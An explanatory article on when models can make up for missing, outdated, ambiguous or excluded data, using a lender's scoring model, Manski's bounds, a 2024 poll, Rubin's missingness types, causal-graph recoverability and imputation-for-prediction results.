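# When machine learning models can make up for missing, outdated or excluded data, and when they cannot

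## What can be wrong with the data a model is given?

The data given to a machine learning model are seldom complete. A patient's file may lack a test result, or a survey may have missed people who had moved away. Sometimes the remaining data constrain the missing part closely enough for a model to fill it in, but when they have no bearing on it, a large model does no better than a small one. Statisticians have long studied this problem as missing data, and it now affects chatbots and decision-making software too. Facts also go out of date, words can have two meanings, and developers remove material before training begins.

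In *Dark Data. Bright Light*, the statistician David Hand uses the term "dark data" for everything an analyst needs but does not have. This includes blank entries, things nobody thought to collect, and details lost to heavy rounding. Hand worries that the unseen data may be very different from the data the analyst can see, which would make an analysis of the visible data alone misleading. This can happen as easily with many millions of records as with a few dozen.

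### What a model does with an input

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as a program that takes in inputs and uses them to predict, classify or generate something. Developers train most current models on many examples rather than writing out the rules. During training, they repeatedly adjust the model's internal numbers, called weights, so that its outputs fit the examples better. People then use the trained model on new inputs, usually with the weights fixed.

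A lender's scoring model is a simple case. It is trained on past customers, using the details the lender held when each one applied (income, address, existing debts) and whether that customer later defaulted or repaid. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, write the details as X and the outcome as y, which is 1 for default and 0 for repayment. The model estimates P(y = 1 | X), the probability of default given those details. It might return 0.08 for a new applicant, and the lender approves the loan if that is low enough. The model uses only the details in X, so two applicants with identical details get the same score, even if one of them lost a job that morning.

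A large language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, learns from a very large body of text. Its input is a prompt, meaning a question or instruction, perhaps with documents attached. It builds its answer piece by piece, at each step computing which continuation is likely given the prompt and the answer so far. Its statements about the world therefore come from the prompt or from patterns it learned in training. *Understanding knowledge gaps in AI models*, a tutorial by Claude's developer, Anthropic, describes the knowledge from training as broad but uneven, solid on well-covered topics and thin on rare, recent or niche ones.

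If a loan officer pastes an applicant's record into a chatbot and asks whether to lend, the chatbot can give a fluent answer even if the record doesn't include the applicant's income. Some scoring models need a number in every column, so somebody has to fill in any missing values first.

### Training data and input

Data can be wrong in the training set or in the input. A fault in the training data gets into the model's weights and affects every answer that depends on it. If the lender's old files make self-employed people look riskier than they are, the model will overestimate the risk of lending to them until someone retrains or corrects it. A fault in the input affects only one answer and is often easier to fix, since the lender can phone the applicant and ask. People who use a commercial language model can rarely inspect its training text, let alone change it.

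A good input can sometimes make up for poor training data. A chatbot whose training text ended before the latest change in interest rates can still use the new rate if the prompt includes it. This is less often possible with a scoring model, because its input has fixed columns and a fact can't be entered without a column for it.

### Four defects in one lender's files

Suppose the lender receives an application with the income box blank. The address comes from an account the applicant opened two years ago, and someone has typed "partner" under "other support". The scoring model learned from records of past customers, which include nobody the lender refused.

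The income is *missing*. The usual remedy is imputation, filling the blank with a value estimated from the data that are present. But a blank can mean that the applicant declined to answer, that a clerk skipped the box, or that there is no income to report. Hand (2020), in *10-Minute Talks*, gives an example from the COVID-19 pandemic. Statisticians had to calculate inflation from a basket of goods that included restaurant meals and haircuts while restaurants and hairdressers were shut. The prices of those meals and haircuts did not exist, and Hand calls it dubious to impute them.

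The address may be *stale*. A stale state is a stored description of the world that was once correct and no longer is. Unlike an ordinary error, a stale address would still match the original form if a clerk checked it. Stale data also differ from late data. *Implementation Guidelines for Data Quality Metrics* (2026) defines timeliness as the degree to which data become available in time after the event they describe, and this address may have reached the lender the same day. Many people stay in one place for two years, so the address's age is a reason to check it but doesn't show that it is wrong.

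The word "partner" is *ambiguous*. It could mean a spouse, whose salary might help to repay the loan, or a business partner, who might bring a share in a firm's debts. The entry is present, correct and up to date, but the lender can't tell which meaning is intended. Requests to language models can be underspecified in a similar way, either because they omit something needed to settle the answer or because they have more than one reasonable reading. For example, the loan officer might type "Does the partner earn enough?" without saying which partner, or enough for what.

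The refused applicants are *excluded*. A lender can see whether accepted customers repay, but it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, so it builds the next model from the accepted customers. Hand points out that these customers got their loans because somebody had already judged them low risk, and they are unlikely to resemble everyone who applies in future. Applicants can also be excluded for reasons that the file does not record. Kozodoi and colleagues mention applicants with a County Court Judgment, a British court order over an unpaid debt, whom staff may reject by hand even when the score is favourable. If the file has no column for such judgments, it cannot show why those applicants are missing.

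Exclusion removes whole rows, or sometimes whole columns, whereas a missing value leaves a gap in a row that is still there. An exclusion that leaves no sign in the data is a hidden exclusion. This happens on a large scale in the training data of language models. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers filter this data to remove duplicates and harmful content, and they can also remove private material and examples that contain dangerous knowledge. The remaining text doesn't show that anything was removed.

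Any of the four problems can occur in the training data or in the input. The training data can include past customers who also left their income blank, and a broker who wants a commission can omit a damaging debt from a new application.

### Marked and unmarked gaps

The blank income is a marked gap, because any person or program reading the record can tell that the value is missing. An unmarked gap is one that nothing in the input shows, such as the refused applicants missing from the training file or the new address of someone who has moved. Hand makes the same distinction between data we know are missing and data we don't know are missing, and borrows Donald Rumsfeld's phrase "known unknowns and unknown unknowns" for it. We can try to do something about a gap we know of, but when we don't know of it, Hand says, "we can blunder into terrible errors."

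Routine quality checks mostly catch gaps that are marked in the data. *Implementation Guidelines for Data Quality Metrics* gives the standard definition of completeness as the degree to which data have values for all *expected* attributes and related records. By this definition, a file of accepted customers with every cell filled in will pass as complete unless somebody expected it to include the refused applicants.

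Whether a gap in the data is marked often depends on how people record and store the data. If a program stores an empty income box as 0, the gap is no longer marked, and the scoring model treats the applicant as having no income. Record-keeping can also make problems easier to notice. A date beside an address gives a reader grounds to doubt that the address is current, and a form with separate boxes for "spouse" and "business partner" replaces a hidden ambiguity with an empty box that a clerk can query. The lender may well keep its refused applications in another database, complete except for the outcome. The model lacks them only when someone exports the training file without them.

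### Random noise and gaps that more data leave open

Data can contain random noise as well as gaps. This noise consists of errors and chance variation that push values up about as often as down, so it averages out over more records. Suppose the lender's applicants earn £34,000 on average, with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of £15,000. The average income of *n* randomly chosen applicants will typically miss the true figure by about £15,000/√*n*, which is £1,500 for a hundred applicants and £150 for ten thousand. Typing errors average out in the same way, provided they do not push values mainly in one direction.

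Now suppose that one applicant in five leaves the income box blank, and that these people earn £50,000 on average while the rest earn £30,000. The true average is still £34,000 (0.8 × 30,000 + 0.2 × 50,000), but the average of the filled boxes is about £30,000. This figure stays about £4,000 too low whether there are ten thousand applicants or ten million, although it looks more precise with ten million.

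In *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences*, the economist Charles Manski (1992) argues that larger samples would sharpen the inferences researchers already make but would not let them make new kinds of inference. For that, they need new knowledge of the population or a sampling process that yields different data. The lender would therefore still lack the missing information if it collected another million of the same forms. It could instead follow up some of the people who left the box blank, or look at payroll records. To learn about the applicants it refuses, it could grant a few loans regardless of score and see whether they are repaid.

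Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, counts missing data and measurement error among the problems that can persist however large the sample grows. Measurement error can persist because it may be systematic rather than random. If every applicant overstates income by a tenth, the average will be a tenth too high no matter how many applicants there are. Economists call the study of such problems identification. A missing value can sometimes be estimated well from the other columns, but this depends partly on why it is missing.

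### Shift, cut-offs, retrieval, agents and abstention

A file can be complete and correct but describe a different situation from the one in which the model is used. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) uses the term distribution shift for a change in the data between training and deployment. The lender faces this after moving from mortgages into student loans, or when a recession changes who applies and who repays.

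Time is a constant source of shift for language models. Their training text ends at a fixed date, the training cut-off, so the period missing from the data grows for as long as people use the model. Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) report in *Dated Data* that different sources within the training data can have different effective cut-offs, so a single published date is only a rough guide. Anthropic's documentation page *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives a cut-off of June 2026 for that model, which was released on September 1, 2026. The same page still lists a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, whose knowledge is reliable only up to February 2025.

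Developers can put newer facts into a model's input. One way is retrieval, which means fetching documents, for instance from the web or a company database, when a question is asked and giving them to the model along with the prompt. A simpler method is to write the fact into the model's standing instructions. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) quotes such a passage from the instructions for Claude Opus 5. It says that Anthropic suspended access to two other models on June 12, 2026 and restored it on July 1, and that the model knows of these events "only from this notice." Such a notice can also become outdated. The passage warns that things may have developed since, and directs the model to look for newer information when it can search.

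These defects matter more when software acts on its own answers. An agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as running code or using websites (Anthropic, 2026), instead of only answering questions. If the lender's chatbot takes "partner" to mean a spouse, the loan officer may notice the mistake, but an agent with access to the payment system could send the money before anyone notices.

The alternative to guessing is abstention. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024) uses the word for any refusal by a language model to answer, and counts human values among the considerations involved. *Twin Worlds* (2026) uses it for a model that does not answer because the question exceeds its knowledge or the available evidence. This narrower meaning is the relevant one for gaps in data, where abstaining means declining to give a definite answer because the information does not support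 one. A scoring system can abstain by passing the file to a human underwriter, and a chatbot can reply that the record contains no income figure. Both need some sign of the gap, such as an empty income box. If an old address has no date beside it, nothing in the record shows that it may be out of date.

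## When can missing information be recovered in principle?

A model can recover missing data only to the extent that the remaining data carry information about them. Suppose a loan form lists three debts and their total. If one of the four numbers is blank, it can be calculated exactly from the other three, because the form has redundancy, meaning it holds one more number than it needs. If the total and one debt are both blank, neither can be calculated, because infinitely many values would fit the two remaining debts. Most real gaps fall between these two cases. For example, a person's postcode and job title narrow down their income but don't determine it.

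The data processing inequality is the mathematical form of this limit. Nothing a model computes from its input can carry more information about an unknown quantity than the input does. For example, software can sharpen a blurred photograph of a number plate, but if two different plates would have left the same blur, the sharpened image can't show which one was photographed. A better model can help only until it has used all the information in the blurred photograph.

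### The reliability ceiling

Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, applies the inequality to language models and defines a reliability ceiling, the share of the uncertainty about the right output that the available input can remove, whatever the model:

R* = I(X;Y) / H(Y)

X is the input and Y is the correct output. H(Y), the entropy of Y, is the uncertainty about the output before the input is known. If each possible output y has probability p(y), then H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y), measured in bits. A fair coin flip has an entropy of one bit. I(X;Y), the mutual information, is the amount by which the input reduces uncertainty about the output. It equals H(Y) − H(Y|X), where H(Y|X) is the average uncertainty that remains once X is known. R* is 0 when the input gives no information about the output and 1 when the input determines it.

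Suppose the right answer is the result of two fair coin flips and the input shows only the first. There are four equally likely results, so H(Y) is 2 bits. The second flip is still unknown, so H(Y|X) is 1 bit, I(X;Y) is 1 bit, and R* is 1/2. The best strategy is to copy the first flip and pick either side for the second. This is right half the time, and no model of any size will do better in the long run.

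The two values of 1/2 match only by coincidence, because R* does not measure accuracy. With ten flips and five of them shown, R* is still 1/2, but the best guess has only a 1 in 32 chance of getting all ten right. R* can also be lower than the accuracy. If 92% of a lender's customers repay and the input is unrelated to repayment, R* is 0, but always guessing "will repay" is right 92% of the time.

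Majumdar divides the shortfall, 1 − R*, into two parts. The resolvable gap is the part that more context would close. In the example above, a photograph of the second coin would close it completely. Majumdar mentions further medical tests, retrieved documents and clearer specifications as real cases. Adding such context raises the ceiling by at most this gap. The subjective gap is the part that no context would close, because the right output depends on taste or judgement and has no fixed value, as with a poem. The two parts equal the whole shortfall only if the input and all the missing context together determine the output. Pure chance, such as a coin nobody has flipped yet, therefore has to count as context that nobody can supply, even though it has nothing to do with taste.

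R* also depends on what counts as the same answer. Programs can differ in their variable names and still do the same job, so the exact text of a program is uncertain even when the specification is complete. If all programs that pass the same tests count as one answer, the ceiling for a fully specified program is 1.

Majumdar acknowledges that nobody can observe R* directly. Computing it requires the true probability of each combination of input and output, and the ceiling describes what a model could achieve if it had learned these probabilities perfectly. A lender has to learn them from its records. If some outcomes are missing, the lender may learn the wrong relation between income and default. Whether this happens depends on why the outcomes are missing.

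### Why a value is missing

In 1976, Donald Rubin sorted missing data into three types by cause, and statisticians still use them. *Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data* (Mohan and Pearl, 2018) illustrates the types with a school that studies its pupils' age, gender and obesity. The school's files give every pupil's age and gender, but some pupils don't report their weight.

If pupils accidentally lose questionnaires that ask their weight, the weights are *missing completely at random*. The gaps are unrelated to anything in the data, and the pupils who answered are a fair sample of the school. If teenagers refuse to answer out of rebelliousness, whatever they weigh, the weights are *missing at random*. Once the recorded data (here, age) are taken into account, whether a weight is missing does not depend on the weight itself. If obese pupils leave the question blank out of embarrassment,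 the weights are *missing not at random*, because whether a weight is missing depends on the weight itself even after the recorded data are taken into account.

"Missing at random" is a confusing name, because the gaps can be very unevenly spread. Suppose a school surveys 100 younger pupils, who all answer, and 100 older pupils, of whom 50 answer. Twenty of the younger pupils are obese, as are 15 of the 50 older pupils who answered, so the rate among everyone who answered is 35 in 150, or about 23%. If the data are missing at random, the 50 older pupils who didn't answer have the same obesity rate as the 50 who did, which is 30%. The rate for the whole school is then 25%, halfway between 20% and 30%. The raw 23% is too low because it gives older pupils too little weight.

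Rubin showed that "missing at random" is the weakest simple condition under which an analyst can ignore the cause of the gaps and still draw correct conclusions. Much standard software relies on this condition. But the school's file would look the same if the 50 pupils had not answered because they were obese, and the true obesity rate would then be 42.5%.

### Bounds that need no assumption about the gap

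Manski published a way of working out what the data establish when the analyst assumes nothing about the missing values. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, set out the derivation. Let y be an outcome between 0 and 1. For a yes-or-no outcome, 1 means yes, and the average of y is the share of people for whom the answer is yes. Let z be 1 for people whose outcome we can see and 0 for the rest. The average over everyone, E(y), is then a weighted average of the two groups:

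E(y) = E(y | z=1) × P(z=1) + E(y | z=0) × P(z=0)

With enough data we can learn three of the four quantities on the right: the average among people whose outcome we see, and the share of people in each group. The fourth, E(y | z=0), is the average among everyone else, and we know only that it lies between 0 and 1. Setting it to 0 gives the lowest possible answer, E(y | z=1) × P(z=1), and setting it to 1 raises that answer by P(z=0), giving the highest. The width of the range therefore equals P(z=0), the share of outcomes that are missing.

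In the school, 35 of the 200 pupils are known to be obese and 50 did not answer. The true rate is between 17.5% (35/200), if none of those 50 are obese, and 42.5% (85/200), if all of them are. The range is 25 percentage points wide because a quarter of the answers are missing.

A quantity is identified if unlimited data of the kind being collected, together with stated assumptions, would determine its value. Here they would only narrow it to between 17.5% and 42.5%. This range is the identification region, the set of values that remain possible given the data and the assumptions. Assuming the data are "missing at random" shrinks the region to a single value, 25%. But the stronger the assumptions, the less credible the conclusion, which Manski calls the "law of decreasing credibility". The bounds also require an outcome with known limits. Income has no upper limit, so one very rich person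 who didn't respond could change the average by almost any amount.

### A poll that 98.6% of voters did not answer

The range can be far wider than in the school example. *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error* (Dominitz and Manski, 2024) analyzes a national *New York Times*/Siena College poll conducted from June 28 to July 2, 2024. (The paper on superintelligence uses the same figures but dates them to May.) The pollsters called more than 113,000 voters and got answers from 1,532, a response rate of about 1.36%. Of those who answered, 49% preferred Donald Trump and 41% Joe Biden. Leaving out the undecided, Trump's share was 0.49/0.90, or 54.4%.

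With no assumption about the voters who did not respond, the lower bound is 0.544 × 0.0136, or 0.007. Adding the 0.986 who did not respond gives an upper bound of 0.994. If responses are missing at random, the answer is exactly 0.544. The poll reported a margin of error of 2.8 points, but that covers only random variation in who was called, not any difference between people who respond and people who don't.

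Pollsters usually try to correct for non-response by weighting, so that each age group, for example, counts in proportion to its size in the population. According to Dominitz and Manski, weighting does not narrow the range of possible results if the pollster knows nothing about the people who did not respond. The same problem remains within each age group, because the young people who answered may differ from those who didn't.

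The range of 0.007 to 0.994 is too wide because nobody seriously thinks that all the non-respondents back one candidate. An assumption between total ignorance and "missing at random" may be easier to defend. Suppose support for Trump among non-respondents is within 5 points of his support among respondents. Since non-respondents are 98.6% of the population, the overall figure can move by at most 0.05 × 0.986, or 0.049. The range becomes 0.495 to 0.593, which is about a tenth as wide but still includes 50%. The poll shows a Trump lead only if the permitted difference is below about 4.5 points, and accounting for sampling error would lower that limit further.

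Ignoring sampling error, the formulas give the following regions under other assumptions. The second and fourth rows use assumptions that Dominitz and Manski consider. For the fourth, they suppose that supporters of the trailing candidate, here Biden, are less willing to answer.

| Assumption about voters who did not respond | Trump's share |
|---|---|
| None | 0.007 to 0.994 |
| Between 30% and 70% of them support Trump | 0.303 to 0.698 |
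| Their support for Trump is within 5 points of respondents' | 0.495 to 0.593 |
| Their support for Trump is up to 10 points lower | 0.445 to 0.544 |
| Missing at random | 0.544 |

All five rows use the same 1,532 answers, so choosing between them requires other evidence, such as a follow-up study of people who hung up or a comparison of earlier polls with election results. The comparison helps only if voters who don't answer polls behave now much as they did then.

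### Does recording more variables help?

Statisticians often defend the assumption that data are "missing at random" by pointing to how much else they know about each person. Dominitz and Manski trace this defence to a 1977 paper in which Rubin argued that the more background variables a survey records, the more likely those variables are to account for who fails to respond. Roderick Little, who often worked with Rubin, reports Rubin's view that the assumption is often justified when the observed data are rich enough, but adds that we usually can't tell from the data whether it holds.

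In the school example, recording another variable can help. Without pupils' ages, the analysts would have only the 23% figure, and they couldn't correct for older pupils being both less likely to respond and more often obese. With ages recorded, they can make that correction, provided that rebelliousness is the only reason pupils don't respond.

Manski replied in 2007 that no general principle supports Rubin's argument, and that outcomes can be missing at random given a short list of variables but not given a longer one. Suppose a school has 1,000 pupils, of whom 200 are obese. By chance, half the obese pupils and half the others miss a weigh-in, so 500 pupils are weighed and 100 of those are obese. This gives the correct estimate of 20%. The school then adds data on who visited the nurse. Everyone who missed the weigh-in had to see the nurse to explain why, and every obese pupil saw the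 nurse for advice. Of the 600 pupils who saw the nurse, only 100 have a recorded weight, and all 100 are obese. An analyst who assumes that weights are missing at random within this group will conclude that all 600 are obese, and the estimate for the school will rise from 20% to 60%.

The extra column does harm because missing the weigh-in and being obese both lead to a visit. Age can't cause this error, because missing a weigh-in doesn't affect anyone's age. So the number of variables matters less than how each one is related to the missing data. Manski is right on the general point, and Mohan and Pearl likewise report warnings against adding variables indiscriminately. Rubin's argument still works when analysts have good reason to think they have recorded the actual causes of non-response.

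Sometimes adjusting for background variables is not enough, however many are recorded, because whether a value is missing depends on the value itself. Economists noticed in the 1970s that people take a job only if the wage is high enough for them, so wage data leave out people whose offers were too low. Rubin's 1976 paper ended with advice that also applies to this case, saying that a statistician "should explicitly consider the process that causes missing data far more often."

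### Will AI choose better assumptions than people do?

If the data don't determine which assumption to make, someone has to use judgment, and a sufficiently capable machine might judge better than a person. Dominitz and Manski doubt that present AI is on the way to doing so. They start from decision theory, in which a decision maker lists the possible states of the world before choosing an action, and they see intelligence as largely the ability to make a realistic list. A pollster's list is too short if it treats 54.4% as certain, and too long if it ignores good evidence about silent voters.

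They then review published work on how machine learning researchers handle missing data. The researchers delete incomplete records, interpolate, impute or weight, and these methods generally rest on some form of "missing at random". They find no work that uses weaker assumptions to give a range of possible answers. They also worry that access to huge numbers of variables will persuade people that missing data are no longer a problem. They do not rule out a future approach that nobody can yet imagine, and admit that they can't see what companies keep private.

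It follows from algebra that no amount of computing power, even a superintelligent machine's, can narrow the range of 0.007 to 0.994 without outside information about the voters who didn't respond. Dominitz and Manski's forecast that machines won't beat people at choosing assumptions has much weaker support, because they report no comparison of experts and models. Their evidence concerns what researchers have tended to do, and that can change. *Identifiable Deep Latent Variable Models for MNAR Data* (2026), for example, develops neural networks for data missing not at random, and states openly that identification is impossible there without some assumption about why the values are missing. Nothing in the technology prevents a model from reporting a range, since Manski's bounds take one line of arithmetic to compute.

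#### Knowledge from other data

One reply to Dominitz and Manski is that a language model can draw on more than the incomplete file. It was trained on a great deal of other material, perhaps including decades of research on who refuses to answer polls, and this might justify a tighter limit than 5 points. Dominitz and Manski could accept this in principle, since they say that a different kind of data can solve the problem. Whether a tighter limit is justified then depends on how much information the training data contains about the missing part.

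In *Large Language Models for Missing Data Imputation*, Mangussi, Pereira and colleagues (2026) deleted up to a fifth of the values from 20 well-known public datasets and tested how well language models could fill them in. In one version, high values were the most likely to be deleted, which makes the data missing not at random. With a fifth of the values gone, the average error, as a fraction of each variable's range, was 0.308 for Gemini 3.0 Flash and 0.345 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, compared with 0.418 for the best of six other methods. But the researchers had chosen the datasets by asking a Gemini model to name some, so the language models had probably seen them in training and may have remembered some of the deleted values. On artificial datasets that no model could have seen, a standard statistical method called MICE did better than the language models.

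*Imputation of Public Opinion Data with Large Language Models* (Holtdirk, Ahnert and colleagues, 2026) found no such advantage when language models filled in more than five million survey answers. It measured how far the filled-in answers distorted the relation between a person's opinions and political ideology. When the chance that an answer was missing depended on the answer itself, the median error in the main test was 0.048 for the best language model set-up, 0.052 for a version of MICE and 0.047 for TabPFN, a model built for tables. So whatever the language models had learned about public opinion gave them no clear lead over methods that used only the table. Both experiments tested guesses at missing values, though, not whether a model can choose or defend an assumption.

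Outside knowledge can also be combined with a survey. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (Wei and Zhu, 2026) uses a model to predict the answers of everyone in a large census file, then corrects the average prediction by the model's average error among people who took the survey. If the model predicts 50% support and its predictions for the people surveyed are 4 points too low on average, the corrected estimate is 54%. Across 83 survey outcomes, corrected averages from models trained on survey data were as precise as those from a survey 7 to 12% larger. Language models gave smaller gains.

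The method assumes that the survey, once weighted, represents the whole population. If people who refuse the survey differ from those who answer, the correction is estimated from an unrepresentative group. The estimate is still right if the model's average error is the same in both groups, even if their opinions differ. This can be easier to believe than "missing at random", especially if the model predicts well, but it is still an assumption about people who did not answer.

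#### Recovering data that are missing not at random

Dominitz and Manski complain that machine learning researchers assume by default that data are "missing at random". Mohan and Pearl use causal graphs to show that this assumption isn't always necessary. Their graphs have an arrow from each cause to its effect, and include whether each value is missing as one of the effects. They call a quantity recoverable if, given the graph, some method would get it right with enough data.

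*Causal Inference in medicine and in health policy, a summary* (2021) gives a simple case. Some patients who had a treatment did not report how they fared, and somebody then accidentally deleted the treatment entry from a handful of records. An outcome can now be missing because of a treatment that is itself missing, so the data are missing not at random. Yet we can still recover how treatment and outcome go together. The deletions were accidental, so the records that show a treatment give the right share of patients who had it. Among patients with the same treatment, those who reported are no different from those who didn't, so the complete records give the right outcomes for each treatment. Multiplying the two gives the answer:

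P(treatment, outcome) = P(outcome | treatment) × P(treatment)

Mohan and Pearl also show how to recover missing information when each of two variables affects whether the other is recorded. Suppose ill people often skip a question about income and rich people often skip one about health, but no one skips a question because of their answer to it. We can calculate the share of people reporting illness who also report their income, and the share of people reporting high income who also report their health. If each share is one half, a rich, ill person had a one in four chance of leaving a complete record, so each such record should count four times. *Weighting-Based Identification and Estimation in Graphical Models of Missing Data* (2026) develops methods of this kind for a broad class of graphs.

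A value is much harder to recover when the value itself affects whether it is missing. Mohan and Pearl show that if the very rich and the very poor won't reveal their incomes, and the survey records only income, no method can recover the true distribution of incomes, even from infinitely many responses. *Response to Discussions of "Causal and Counterfactual Views of Missing Data Models"* (2025) gives surveys on income and sensitive health questions as common examples, and adds that a graph alone never identifies a model of this kind.

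Even here, an additional fact can sometimes help. In one of Mohan and Pearl's examples, work experience affects income, and only income affects whether people report their income. Suppose a survey records everyone's experience, and half are experienced. Among people who report their income, 80% of high earners and 30% of low earners are experienced. These percentages are reliable because people with the same income are equally likely to report it, whatever their experience. If *p* is the true share of high earners, then 0.8*p* + 0.3(1 − *p*) = 0.5, so *p* is 0.4. If three-quarters of the high earners had refused to answer and all the low earners had replied, only 14% of the reported incomes would be high, but the calculation would still put the true share at 40%. This works because there are only two income levels and the share of experienced people differs between them.

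For a broad class of graphs, *Recursive Equations For Imputation Of Missing Not At Random Data* (2025) describes an exact test of whether the full distribution of the data, together with the pattern of gaps, can be recovered. In the basic form, without hidden common causes, the graph alone makes this distribution recoverable if and only if it meets two conditions. No variable may affect whether its own value is missing, and no variable's value may affect whether a second variable is missing if the first being missing also affects this. The test requires that every combination of values has some chance of being fully observed. A computer can check the two conditions for any such graph.

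These results weaken the complaint that there is little between "missing at random" and a very wide range, but someone still has to judge which arrows to draw. Mohan and Pearl point out that recoverability depends on the question and the graph, not on the data. *Selecting among Missingness Models for Sequential Outcomes with Nonignorable Nonresponse* (2026) compares rival graphs for studies that measure people twice. People's chance of missing the second measurement depends on whether they missed the first in one group of graphs, and on the result of the first in another. A clinic might see the first pattern if it stops inviting patients who miss a visit, and the second if patients with bad results stay away.

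Incomplete data can sometimes rule out a graph by contradicting what it implies. When both graphs fit the records, choosing between them takes knowledge of how the clinic works. A language model might have that knowledge and might apply it better than a researcher, which would refute Dominitz and Manski's forecast. Testing this would require giving people and models the same incomplete datasets, asking each for an assumption, and comparing the results with values that the study later recovered.

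## How well do models predict when some values are blank?

A lender can predict default without knowing an applicant's missing income if it knows how often people with similar records default, and it may already have data on that. Suppose 1,000 of its past customers left the income box blank, and 120 later defaulted. The lender can estimate that the next applicant with a blank income has about a 12% risk of default, without guessing anyone's income or knowing why they left the box empty. This works as long as new blanks arise in the same way as the old ones.

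Manski's bounds don't apply to the lender's predictions because the lender has seen the outcomes, which were missing in the *New York Times*/Siena poll. The lender is estimating P(y = 1 | x_obs, m), where y is the outcome, x_obs is the values that are present, and m records which columns are blank. Its files contain all three. The bounds would apply if the lender wanted to know its customers' average income, because some incomes are blank.

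The best available prediction can still be poor. The 12% risk might be an average over some people with a 2% risk and others with a 30% risk. If only income distinguishes the two groups, no method can tell them apart when their incomes are missing.

Counting also becomes impractical when many columns have blanks. Twenty columns that can each be blank or filled have 2²⁰ possible patterns, or just over a million, most of which will never occur in the lender's files. A model therefore has to apply what it learns from one pattern to others.

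### Ways of handling a blank

The simplest way to fill in missing incomes is mean imputation, which puts the average recorded income, say £34,000, in every blank. This ignores the rest of the record, even though an applicant who pays £2,000 a month in rent probably earns more than £34,000.

A more careful method learns from past records how income relates to rent, occupation and debts, then uses those columns to predict the missing income. If rent is sometimes blank too, the method can start by filling each gap with its column's average. It then re-estimates the missing incomes using the rents, re-estimates the missing rents using the new incomes, and keeps cycling through the columns. MICE and missForest both work this way, and missForest uses random forests (averages of many decision trees), which can capture relationships that aren't straight lines.

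Both methods hide which incomes are real. To keep that information, the lender can add a column, called a missingness indicator, that is 1 where the income was blank and 0 elsewhere. A simple linear model would then compute

score = a + b × income + c × blank

where training sets a, b and c. For an applicant with a filled-in income of £34,000, the score is a + 34,000b + c. If the lender had filled the blanks with zero instead, training would have made c larger by 34,000b, and every score would have come out the same. So in this model, once the blanks are marked, it makes no difference which constant fills them.

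Some models accept blanks directly. A decision tree sorts loan applicants with a series of questions, such as whether their income is below £25,000, and predicts from the past outcomes of the group each applicant ends up in. XGBoost, a widely used program that combines many small trees, tries sending applicants with blanks down each branch during training and keeps the choice that gives the smaller error. If 15% of low earners default, 4% of the others do, and 12% of people with blank incomes do, XGBoost puts the people with blank incomes with the low earners because their default rates are closer, even though their incomes may not be low.

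Neural networks for tables can do something similar. One called SAINT learns a separate code for "blank" in each column. Tabular foundation models are a newer approach. Developers trained the best known, TabPFN, in advance on a very large number of artificial tables. The lender gives it the past records and the new applicant in one input, and it returns a prediction without further training. TabPFN accepts blank cells, so it can use the outcomes of earlier customers with blank incomes when it scores a new applicant whose income is also blank. Researchers have studied the effect of faulty data on tabular foundation models much less than on older models.

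### Why almost any filled-in value can work

Le Morvan, Josse and colleagues (2021) proved in *What's a good imputation to predict with missing values?* that, for almost any rule for filling in blanks, a flexible enough model trained on the filled-in table approaches the best possible prediction as the amount of training data grows. This holds whatever caused the blanks, even when data are missing not at random, where most methods of estimating the missing values themselves fail.

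The proof depends on the learner being able to tell which values were blank. Suppose the lender fills every blank income with £34,127.46. Hardly anyone earns exactly that amount, so a flexible learner can treat it as a code for "blank" and assign it a 12% risk.

The same thing happens when the filled values vary. On a chart of rent against income, complete records are scattered over the whole area. If the lender computes missing incomes from rent and missing rents from income, the records with filled-in incomes lie on one curve and those with filled-in rents lie on another. The two curves normally cross only at isolated points, so a record's position shows which value was missing. The word "almost" in the theorem excludes rules for which this fails. For example, if the rule for rent is the exact reverse of the rule for income, the two curves coincide and the learner can't tell the two kinds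 of record apart.

The theorem assumes columns with continuous values. If the lender fills in 0 when the number of children is blank, those applicants look the same as people who have no children. An indicator column solves this. For columns that hold categories, the lender can make "blank" another category.

The theorem also doesn't specify how much data is enough. Le Morvan and colleagues show that even with perfect estimates of the missing values, learning to predict the outcome can be difficult. Suppose an applicant's other details suggest an income of either £10,000 or £50,000, with equal probability. The default risk is 16% at the lower income and 2% at the higher one, so the right prediction is 9%. The best single estimate of the income is £30,000, but people who actually earn £30,000 might default only 5% of the time. The model has to predict 5% for a recorded £30,000 and 9% for a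 filled-in £30,000, and sudden jumps like this take a lot of data to learn. If risk were a straight-line function of income, the two predictions would agree. The problem is also small when the other columns predict income accurately.

Filling blanks with a constant can complicate prediction. Even if the outcome depends linearly on the complete data, the best predictor after filling can need a different linear rule for each pattern of blanks. Le Morvan and colleagues suggest training a model to fill the blanks and predict the outcome together. In their simulations, a neural network that did this predicted better than methods that did the two steps separately.

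### How much does better imputation help?

The theorem concerns unlimited data, so Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2024), in *Imputation for prediction*, measured how well models predict with ordinary amounts. They took 19 datasets of numerical columns and deleted either 20% or 50% of the values completely at random. They filled the gaps in four ways, ranging from the plain mean to missForest, and trained three kinds of model on the results: a basic neural network, SAINT and XGBoost. They ran each combination with and without an indicator column, and also gave the incomplete tables directly to SAINT and XGBoost. They repeated each of these 26 set-ups on ten random splits of the data. Including tuning, the experiment took around a million runs.

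They scored both the filled-in values and the final predictions by R², the share of the variation that a model explains. R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. Better imputation usually went with better prediction, but the gain in prediction was typically at most a tenth of the gain in imputation. For XGBoost, the strongest of the three models, it was at most about a fortieth. At the 50% deletion rate, the best imputation method beat filling in the mean by about 0.3 in R², which would improve XGBoost's predictions by only about 0.0075.

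Values deleted completely at random are the easiest to estimate, so Le Morvan and Varoquaux expect better imputation to help even less on real data. They tested this by making high values more likely to be missing. Without an indicator of which values were missing, better imputation then made XGBoost and SAINT slightly worse on average. This is probably because the models could use the mean as a sign that a value had been filled in, whereas realistic estimates looked like observed data.

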